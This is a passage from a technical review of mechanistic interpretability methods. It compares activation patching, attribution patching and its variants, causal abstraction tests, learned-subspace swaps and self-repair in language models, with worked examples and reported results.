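Nanda repeated this for every layer and position. In the early layers, patching the position of the changed word restored the answer "Mary". After layers 7 and 8, patching the last position, where the model makes its prediction, restored it. The information about who gives the bag therefore moves from the changed word to the last position around layers 7 and 8.

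The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. The next word in both prompts should be a name, so patching between them does not show why the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word. The activations before the changed word are identical in the two runs, so replacing them has no effect.

Researchers can also insert corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. Nanda considers it stronger evidence when inserting one clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but most later studies of first-order estimates insert corrupted activations into the clean run.

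### Attribution patching

Each patch needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches at once. Let $M$ be the logit difference as a function of one activation, $a$ the activation's value in the run being altered, and $a'$ its value on the other prompt. Keeping only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla M(a).$$

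The left side is the effect that activation patching measures, and the right side is the attribution patching estimate. The estimate has the same form as gradient times input, with the second prompt as the baseline. Two forward runs give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every activation in the model.

For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so Nanda estimates that it is 30,000 times faster. The estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, but the actual effects of replacing each head may not add up to the effect of replacing the whole layer.

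Nanda found the first-order approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. A large replacement moves the activation further from the point where the gradient was measured, so the network's nonlinearity can add more error to the estimate.

The size of the error also depends on the output measure. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends logit differences because most patching effects are linear and additive in the logits, while log-probabilities can saturate. In a test on one layer of neurons in Pythia-410M, a small language model, Zhang and Wang found errors of 33% for a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a log-probability, so changing the output measure removed only a small part of the error there.

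The accuracy of first-order estimates can differ greatly between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and actual effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but their actual effect was negative.

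### A weak correlation with a useful ranking

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections between components, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). One backward pass is still enough, because a component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, and the derivative with respect to each term equals the derivative with respect to the sum. They averaged the absolute estimates over many pairs of prompts and kept the connections with the highest scores.

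They compared the results with circuits that people had worked out by hand for three tasks: Nanda's name-tracking task, completing a range of years with a later year, and completing the documentation of a computer function. EAP recovered the circuit best on two of the tasks. On the other task, a version of ACDC, which uses actual replacements, did best.

Yet the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the actual effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) on the documentation task, the only one where Syed and colleagues made this comparison. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope doesn't establish this, because scatter alone can explain a slope of about one half. In ordinary linear regression, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here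 is about 0.52, so the estimates and the actual effects had nearly the same spread.

For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues changed the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. These outliers were all connections from the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Syed and colleagues suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

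Estimates can correlate weakly with actual effects and still recover a circuit well, because recovery only requires the circuit's connections to score higher than the rest. Suppose a circuit's three connections have actual effects of 3, 2 and 1 but estimates of 1, 1 and 6, and three connections outside it have effects and estimates of 0. Keeping the three connections with the highest estimates recovers the circuit perfectly, but the $R^2$ between estimates and effects is only 0.04. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect reference. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, a combination that beat EAP alone on the documentation task.

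### Effects hidden by saturation and cancellation

When researchers check the highest estimates by replacement, an overestimate leads to one unnecessary run, but they may never check a component whose effect is badly underestimated. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common causes of such underestimates and proposed a fix for each. They call the method with both fixes AtP\*.

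Saturated attention is one reason a first-order estimate can be far smaller than the effect of an actual replacement. An attention head gives each token a weight, which depends on the match between a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the token. If only one key changes, the weight $w$ on its token follows the curve $w = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how much better that token matches than the others. At $s = 8$, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If a replacement lowers $s$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.003.

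The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the first-order estimate only for the rest of the network. In the example, this means multiplying the actual change in the attention weight, −0.88, by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 on the output and an indirect effect of −9 through later layers, for a total effect of +1. If the indirect effect is estimated as −10, an error of 11%, the estimated total is zero. GradDrop fixes this by running one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the −10, the estimate is the direct effect of +10, so the component's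 score is no longer zero.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many runs it would take to find and confirm the components with the largest actual effects. Plain attribution patching did better than the gradient-free alternatives, such as replacing components in random groups, and AtP\* did better still. For attention components, most of the improvement came from the attention fix. The estimates were only somewhat less useful when the two prompts were unrelated, even though unrelated prompts make the replacements much less precise.

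GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation often depended on the particular pair. The paper therefore recommends plain attribution patching for neurons on large sets of prompts. It tested how well the methods ranked components but did not report how close the estimated effects were to the actual ones.

### Gradients from more than one point

Integrated gradients can reduce the error from saturation. If we move one head at a time from its old activation to its new one, the estimate converges to the actual effect of replacing that head as we use more points along the path. With 10 points per head, this takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing each head takes 1,024 forward runs and gives the exact effect, so this version of integrated gradients is useful for testing the theory but doesn't save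 compute.

EAP-IG, the variant researchers use to find circuits, moves many activations together. Zhang and Wang explain that the number of passes then depends only on the number of points, but the scores include interactions between components. In the earlier redundancy example, $\min(1, a + b)$, each input therefore scores 0.5 although removing it alone has no effect. This score is wrong as a prediction of the effect of replacing one component, but it helps to find redundant parts of a circuit.

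A single gradient can also be more accurate if it is taken halfway between the two activations. For $M(a) = a - a^2 + a^3$, increasing $a$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and the derivative at the midpoint gives an estimate of 0.75. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that estimates from midpoint gradients come close to the actual effect of replacing a whole state. It also proves that, for data sets containing every pair of inputs in both directions, the error from starting-point gradients is, to leading order, −2 times the error from midpoint gradients. In the cubic example, the derivatives at the two ends are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the error is +0.5, compared with −0.25 for the midpoint.

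### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang also try to predict the error of each estimate from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$. Their reliability score is the size of this term divided by the size of the estimate, so a high score indicates an unreliable estimate. Their Hessian-vector correction adds this term to the estimate.

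The second derivatives depend on every later operation in the network. Suppose a neuron applies an activation function $f$ to its input $z$, and the rest of the network turns the result into the output, so that $M = g(f(z))$. Then

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = g''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\, f''(z).$$

Zhang and Wang compared the network's curvature with the neuron's local curvature, $f''(z)$. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the first-order estimates with $f''(z)$ alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that the first-order error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinearity at the replaced component.

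Their other results contradict this for neurons. Replacing a neuron's value before its activation function has the same effect as making the corresponding replacement after it. But in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% with the gradient taken before the activation function and 4.3% with the gradient taken after, so most of the error in the first case comes from the activation function. The near-zero correlation doesn't rule this out, because $f''(z)$ leaves out the factor $g'$, which can differ in size and sign between neurons. Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this error by taking the gradient after the activation function, which requires no extra computation.

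To test the correction on attention heads, Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five heads with the largest actual effects, as a percentage of the range of actual effects. They also tested the multi-step version, using five steps. They judged that applying integrated gradients to one head at a time was too slow for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
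|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name-tracking | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, name-tracking | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name-tracking | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |

On name-tracking, the five-step version removed most of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, because the replacements were too large for a second-order approximation.

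The correction helped much less on factual recall. For Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction and integrated gradients had nearly the same error, even though they approximate the curve differently and both should approach the actual effect as the steps get smaller. In two other models, their errors on this task differed by at most 0.5 percentage points. Both methods may have missed the same sharp bend in the curve, or the estimates and the replacements may have measured slightly different things. In either case, first-order scores on this task predicted effect sizes poorly, even for the most important heads.

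The type of replacement may also explain some of the difference between tasks. The second prompt swapped one name for another in the name-tracking task but contained a random token in the factual recall task. In a separate test, Zhang and Wang replaced one landmark with another, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With these replacements, one correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

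Zhang and Wang compute the correction for all components together, which takes less than three times as long as attribution patching. But a joint calculation gives component $i$ the term $\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other component $j$. Replacing component $i$ alone involves only $H_{ii}$. Computing each component's own term takes extra backward passes per component, while one forward run with that component replaced would give the exact effect.

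The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning of large errors. In a sample of 3,600 results from Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half came from components with scores above 0.3. However, 40% of all components scored above 0.3, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes.

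The clearest example is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11), which detects repeated words in the name-tracking task. It ranks 7th of 144 heads by actual effect (0.765) but 27th by first-order estimate (0.174). The reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but the estimate still misses almost half of the actual effect.

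### Changing the backward pass or measuring the errors

RelP and GIM keep the speed of a single backward pass but change how it is calculated. RelP, or relevance patching, replaces derivatives with other coefficients that pass credit back through the network. Zhang and Wang say it improves circuit discovery, but they leave it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

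GIM changes how gradients pass through the softmax in attention. If two tokens carry the same information, lowering the weight on one shifts attention to the other, and the output may hardly change. The ordinary gradient includes the effect of this shift, so both tokens can receive low scores. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents the shift.

On GPT-2 name-tracking, GIM had an error of 54.71% on Zhang and Wang's measure, against 18.07% for ordinary attribution patching. It was also significantly worse on almost every other task. The gap partly reflects different aims, because compensation also occurs when someone actually replaces a single component. A method that leaves compensation out may be better at finding all the parts of a circuit but worse at predicting the effect of single replacements. In another comparison, however, of attention heads in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced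 the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. AtP\* reduced it to 2.9% and the Hessian-vector correction to 1.0%.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses actual replacements to correct the first-order estimates, without changing the backward pass. On one prompt, it replaces a sample of neurons spread evenly from the lowest estimates to the highest. It then adds the median error in the sample to the estimates of all the neurons it has not measured, and uses its remaining replacements on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 replacements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error on three tasks by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to replace only the neurons with the largest estimates.

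The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. Even with a good sample, the correction does little to find missed neurons, because it adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate. This keeps the estimates in the same order, though it can change which are furthest from zero.

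The method can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the component's average estimate on new prompts without further replacements. For attention heads on factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models. On name-tracking in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. On each prompt, the method had learned only from the heads with large estimates, and their errors there may not have been typical of the same heads on other prompts.

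### Scoring whole circuits

Accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a good circuit, because components interact. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests circuits by making many replacements at once. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, including name-tracking, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A method ranks the components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top $k$ as they are while replacing the rest with values from the other prompt. If $m_k$ is the resulting logit difference, faithfulness is

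$$\frac{m_k - m_0}{m_{\mathrm{all}} - m_0},$$

where $m_0$ is the result when everything is replaced and $m_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the result for the unaltered model. It is 1 when the circuit reproduces the model's logit difference. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the fraction of the model kept. A second score, CMD, measures how far the curve is from 1, so lower is better.

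CPR and CMD can favour different methods. In all of six combinations that Zhang and Wang tested, EAP-IG had a higher CPR than plain EAP. Its CMD was better (lower) in three of them and worse in the other three, which were the tests on Gemma-2-2B. Their five-step Hessian-vector correction, calculated separately for each connection, beat both methods on both scores in five of the six combinations.

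In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the ranking directly. They give each component a score $s_i$, initially zero, and choose a random budget $k$ at each training step. Each component keeps a fraction $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ of its own activation and takes the rest from the other prompt. The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the attention example, and the constant $c_k$ makes the fractions add up to $k$. The researchers run the partly altered model, measure how well it preserves the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent. Since the budget keeps changing, the scores have to work for both small and large circuits.

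This method is closely related mathematically to first-order scores. Its gradient at the first training step is equivalent to gradient times the difference in activations, apart from subtracting an average, and a single training step gives a form of integrated gradients in expectation. With further training, the method repeatedly measures how the model responds to combinations of replacements, so its final result is no longer a first-order score. It learns one ranking for a whole task, which can take thousands of training steps.

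It ranked first on the MIB leaderboard in September 2026, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. But a score of 5.6 means average faithfulness was far above 1, so the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a method replaces components that work against the right answer. The model uses those components too, so a circuit without them doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

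Arora and colleagues point out this problem and also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits that contain at least half of the model. They therefore add a measure that gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often the model still prefers the original answer. On this measure, their method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component, so its advantage is much less clear when the aim is to find a small circuit that preserves the model's answers.

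Their comparison also shows where first-order scores are inaccurate. The trained ranking differed from those of the weaker gradient-based methods on MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that contain its neurons, but not on attention heads. The rankings from actual replacements were closer to the trained ranking. This is consistent with Nanda's warning, because an MLP block's output is a large activation.

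### Screening by derivative and confirming by replacement

Researchers usually estimate every component's effect with attribution patching, sort the components by the size of the estimate, and measure the top ones by actual replacement. This takes far less computation than replacing every component. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Replacing the top 1,000 on the list gives their exact effects, however poor the estimates were.

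Researchers who replace only the top-ranked components know much less about those further down the list. In GPT-2, a researcher who replaced only the 20 heads with the highest estimates would have missed L4H11, although it has the seventh-largest actual effect. Checking the reliability score could have revealed this head. The score is also high, at about 5, for the saturated attention weight in the earlier example. But correcting that estimate would raise the predicted fall in the weight from 0.003 to only 0.02, while the actual fall is 0.88. When the score is this high, replacing the component is safer than relying on the correction.

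Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check on components that nobody has replaced individually. They replace random subsets of these components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. After enough runs, this gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the screening missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up, so it is less reliable when components can compensate for one another.

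Averaging over prompts can also hide a component. Kramár and colleagues found some components that responded only to a particular name in the name-tracking task. Such a component can be decisive on a few prompts, yet its average effect can be too small for it to rank near the top.

First-order screening is most useful for small, numerous components such as neurons and attention heads. With short prompts, there are few enough layers and residual stream positions to replace every one directly. Nanda also expects first-order estimates to be least accurate for these large activations.

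## What replacement experiments establish, and how they can mislead

A replacement experiment measures how the output changes when one activation is set to a particular value and the rest of the network responds. That makes it the right reference for checking a first-order estimate of the same change. A claim of causal use is broader, and different experiments support different parts of it. Removing an activation tests whether the output depends on it. Restoring it in a run that lacks it tests whether it is enough to bring the output back, and limiting the change to one route tests whether the effect reaches the output that way.

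### Removing, restoring and tracing a route

Setting an activation to zero removes everything in it, including any constant part that later layers depend on. Setting it to its average keeps the constant part and removes the differences between inputs, but the average can be a value that no input produces. For example, a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may have an average of 5. Resample ablation uses the value from another input, which is realistic on its own but brings in information about that input, so the results vary with the input sampled.

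Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on some input, $a'$ its activation on a matched input with the opposite answer, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing $a$ with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs by setting the neuron to the midpoint of its two values, and −1 swaps in the value from the other input. Suppose the neuron is at 8 on a true statement and at 2 on a false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.67, well past the value for the false statement. Setting it to an average of 6 gives a dose of 0.33, which leaves a third of the signal. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of 1.67, which strengthens the signal that zeroing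 was meant to remove.

Even a well-chosen ablation tests only whether a component is needed while the rest of the network is intact. In the redundancy example, $\min(1, a + b)$ with $a = b = 1$, removing $a$ alone has no effect, but restoring $a$ alone after both inputs are removed raises the output from 0 to 1. With $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ and the same inputs, removing $a$ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, but restoring $a$ alone has no effect.

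| Function | Fall in output when $a$ is removed at (1, 1) | Rise in output when $a$ is restored at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a + b)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ | 1 | 0 |

Either input alone is enough in the first function, whereas both are needed in the second. Someone who ran only one of the two experiments would therefore miss the role of $a$ in one of these functions.

Restoring an activation is also a limited test, because the corrupted run already supplies everything the two prompts share. In Nanda's name-tracking example, this includes whatever makes the model predict a name at all, so the experiment doesn't test that part of the computation.

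Path patching gives the changed activation to one chosen later component, while the others receive the original. In the two-unit network, it separates the effect of $x_2$ through $h_2$ from the opposite effect through $h_1$. This is practical in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum, so software can replace a single earlier contribution in one attention head's input and leave every other head's input unchanged. The simplest path goes directly from a component to the logits, with all other components held at their original values. Only components at the last token position can affect the next token directly, because information from other positions has to pass through an attention head first.

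### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

These experiments can show that an activation matters without showing what information it carries. To test a claim about information, researchers use an interchange intervention, in which the replacement value comes from a second input and the hypothesis predicts the exact output. The Stanford AI Lab example of the network that adds three numbers shows the full procedure:

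1. Write the hypothesis as a small program. It computes $S_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and then adds $x_3$. Suppose that a hidden state $L_3$ in the network carries $S_1$.
2. Run the program on $(1, 3, 5)$, which gives $S_1 = 4$ and an output of 9, and on $(4, 5, 6)$, which gives $S_1 = 9$ and an output of 15.
3. Run the program on $(1, 3, 5)$ again, but set $S_1$ to 9. The output is $9 + 5 = 14$.
4. Do the same in the network. Store $L_3$ from the run on $(4, 5, 6)$, insert it into a run on $(1, 3, 5)$, and check whether the output is 14.

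An output of 14 would rule out three alternatives. If $L_3$ carried only the first number, the output would be $4 + 3 + 5 = 12$. If it fixed the whole answer, the output would be 15, and if it did nothing, the output would be 9. The second input must be chosen so that the hypothesis and the alternatives predict different outputs. With $(2, 2, 6)$, the partial sum is again 4, so the hypothesis predicts 9, the same as if $L_3$ did nothing.

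If the network and the program agree for every pair of inputs and every matched variable, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchanges in which the network gives the output the program predicts. A network can give the correct output for every ordinary input and still have low interchange intervention accuracy, because it computes its outputs differently from the program.

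A large network has far too many states and groups of states to test them all. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests using probes and attribution scores to choose likely candidates. As with other first-order screening, the attribution scores can miss a state whose effect is saturated.

Full agreement does not show that the network carries out the program's steps. Suppose the hidden units copy the three inputs and the output layer adds them all at once. Swapping the first two units together gives $4 + 5 + 5 = 14$, as predicted, although no step of the network adds just those two numbers. A program that adds the last two numbers first also passes. It predicts $1 + 11 = 12$, and swapping the last two units gives $1 + 5 + 6 = 12$. The experiment therefore does not single out one algorithm. It does establish that the swapped units carry the partial sum and that the output depends on it in the predicted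 way, which is most of what causal use requires.

### Learned subspaces

Swapping whole neurons works only if each neuron has a single role. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a direction or subspace instead. To copy the information along a unit vector $v$ from input $A$ into a run on input $B$, it changes $B$'s activation to

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v,$$

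which leaves everything at right angles to $v$ alone. Gradient descent adjusts $v$ until the outputs after the swap match the program's predictions as often as possible. In the network that copies its inputs, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ works. It turns $(1, 3, 5)$ into $(3.5, 5.5, 5)$, which adds up to 14.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied DAS to the name-tracking task in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 encode which of the two names comes first, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to select which name to copy. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream between these two groups. Swapping the activation along this direction made the model give the wrong name in 74.8% of cases.

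They also found a direction without any training, by differentiating the later heads' preference for one name over the other with respect to the residual stream. Swapping along this gradient changed 45.1% of the answers. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Here the derivative gave a direction that the network appears to use, and a replacement experiment confirmed it. The researchers had good reason to expect this, because the steps from the residual stream to the attention scores are nearly linear and they already knew which heads read the information.

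DAS can only rotate the activation space, and more flexible ways of matching a network to a program make the test easier to pass. In the network that copies its three inputs, for example, a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map could decode the three numbers, compute the intermediate values of any program that adds them correctly, change one of those values, and then construct three new numbers with the sum the program predicts. The network would pass the test even though the map had computed the intermediate values. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if the map is unrestricted. They also observed that even a linear map sometimes gives an interchange accuracy higher than the network's accuracy on the task, and suggested that the map may be learning the task.

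To control for this, researchers should restrict the map, train it on many examples and test it on different ones. They should also run the same search on a network with random weights, because CausalGym found that DAS produces causal effects even in untrained models.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can have a small effect because later layers make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, averaging over 15 of these because single replacements gave noisy results. They then measured how later layers' direct effects changed. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the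 model's top answer, lowered it less after an ablation.

When middle layers were ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. One earlier explanation was that models learn to compensate because they are often trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the model. This model was trained without dropout, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families, though it was usually incomplete and varied widely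 from token to token. On some tokens the later layers overcompensated, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from normalisation. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so LayerNorm divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number and they grow. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation increases everything else by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by only 0.31. The rescaling has hidden almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head they examined, rescaling amplified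 the other contributions on every token after zero ablation and on about 91% of tokens after resample ablation.

Another mechanism is erasure. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one reads this and subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the early component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, even though no other component has activated to compensate. The total derivative with respect to the early component's contribution is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$, so a first-order score agrees with the ablation, and both give only 30% of the direct effect.

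Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They tested four language models on judging statements true or false, a task where one or two neurons produced more than half of the effect. They changed the signal in these core neurons step by step and measured how much other directions in the model contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after damage would contribute a steady amount and then jump. Instead, the contributions changed along nearly straight lines,

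$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons and $\gamma$ is the slope. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means the direction was already working against the core signal before anyone intervened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

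This is good evidence that compensation on this task is gradual and already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that all self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the straight lines held only within the normal range of the core signal. In GPT-2's name-tracking circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest, so how much each mechanism contributes seems to depend on the task and the component.

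Under self-repair, an ablation correctly shows that the output changes little without the component, but it does not show that the component does little in the intact model. Comparing the component's direct effect with the effect of ablating it reveals the difference, and path patching can show which later components compensate. Ablating the component together with a suspected backup tests whether the backup is one of them. Rushing and Nanda also advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed. They are less worried about self-repair in circuit searches, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and partial compensation rarely hides them.

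### A dormant pathway

Self-repair makes a component that matters look unimportant. Swapping a learned subspace can produce the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input $x$. The first unit carries $x$, but the output does not depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output.

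We now swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. If the input is 1 and the swapped-in value comes from an input of 5, the hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would under a perfect interchange. But the swap works by converting a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, into activity in the second unit that no input produces.

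The direction also passes every other test. A probe can recover $x$ from the activation along it, and the output is sensitive to it, with a derivative of $\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying that derivative by the change in activation along the direction gives 4, exactly the effect of the swap. Decodability, sensitivity and a successful replacement therefore do not establish causal use, even together, because the information can come from one part of the direction and the effect from another.

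Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction on the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the name-tracking task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. They split the learned direction into a part that affects the layer's output and a part that doesn't, then swapped activity along each part separately. For comparison, they did the same with their direction in the residual stream, where the "read" part is the one that the three main name-copying heads can read. A fall of more than 100% in the table means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

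| What was swapped | MLP neurons: fall in logit difference | MLP neurons: answers changed | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

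Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect in the MLP but hardly changes it in the residual stream. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that pass information through the residual stream.

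Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so even a good direction can have a large ignored part. Their example is the third unit of the small network, which plainly passes the input on. They calculate that swapping only the part of this unit's direction that later weights read gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this check would reject a correct direction.

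That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45. Swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and with that correction the output is 5 and the third unit passes. However, the misleading direction passes too, because the output depends on only one direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, and both candidates have the same component along it after rescaling. The small network therefore cannot show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden layer exchanges the misleading direction and the third unit. Calling the misleading direction an illusion depends on treating parts such as MLP layers as meaningful units. They defend this for real transformers, where they argue that different kinds of component do different jobs.

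Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the model's probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this experiment the average difference started at about 3.5, so the 46.7% fall was much larger in absolute terms than the fall in that example. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that three effects of this size would together change it.

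The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may simply force one particular answer. Testing it on facts not used in training would show whether it encodes anything more general.

The two groups agree on what the swap does to the output, but disagree about whether to describe the result as an error or as a discovery of causal structure that the network does not normally display. The most important result for the question of causal use is that replacing the MLP layer's whole activation with its activation on the other input does not move the answer towards the other name. The layer could still contain two useful signals that cancel, but the success with random weights makes this less likely. Makelov and colleagues recommend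 searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a position has to pass through, and checking which components write to and read from any direction found.

### Effects larger than the whole state's

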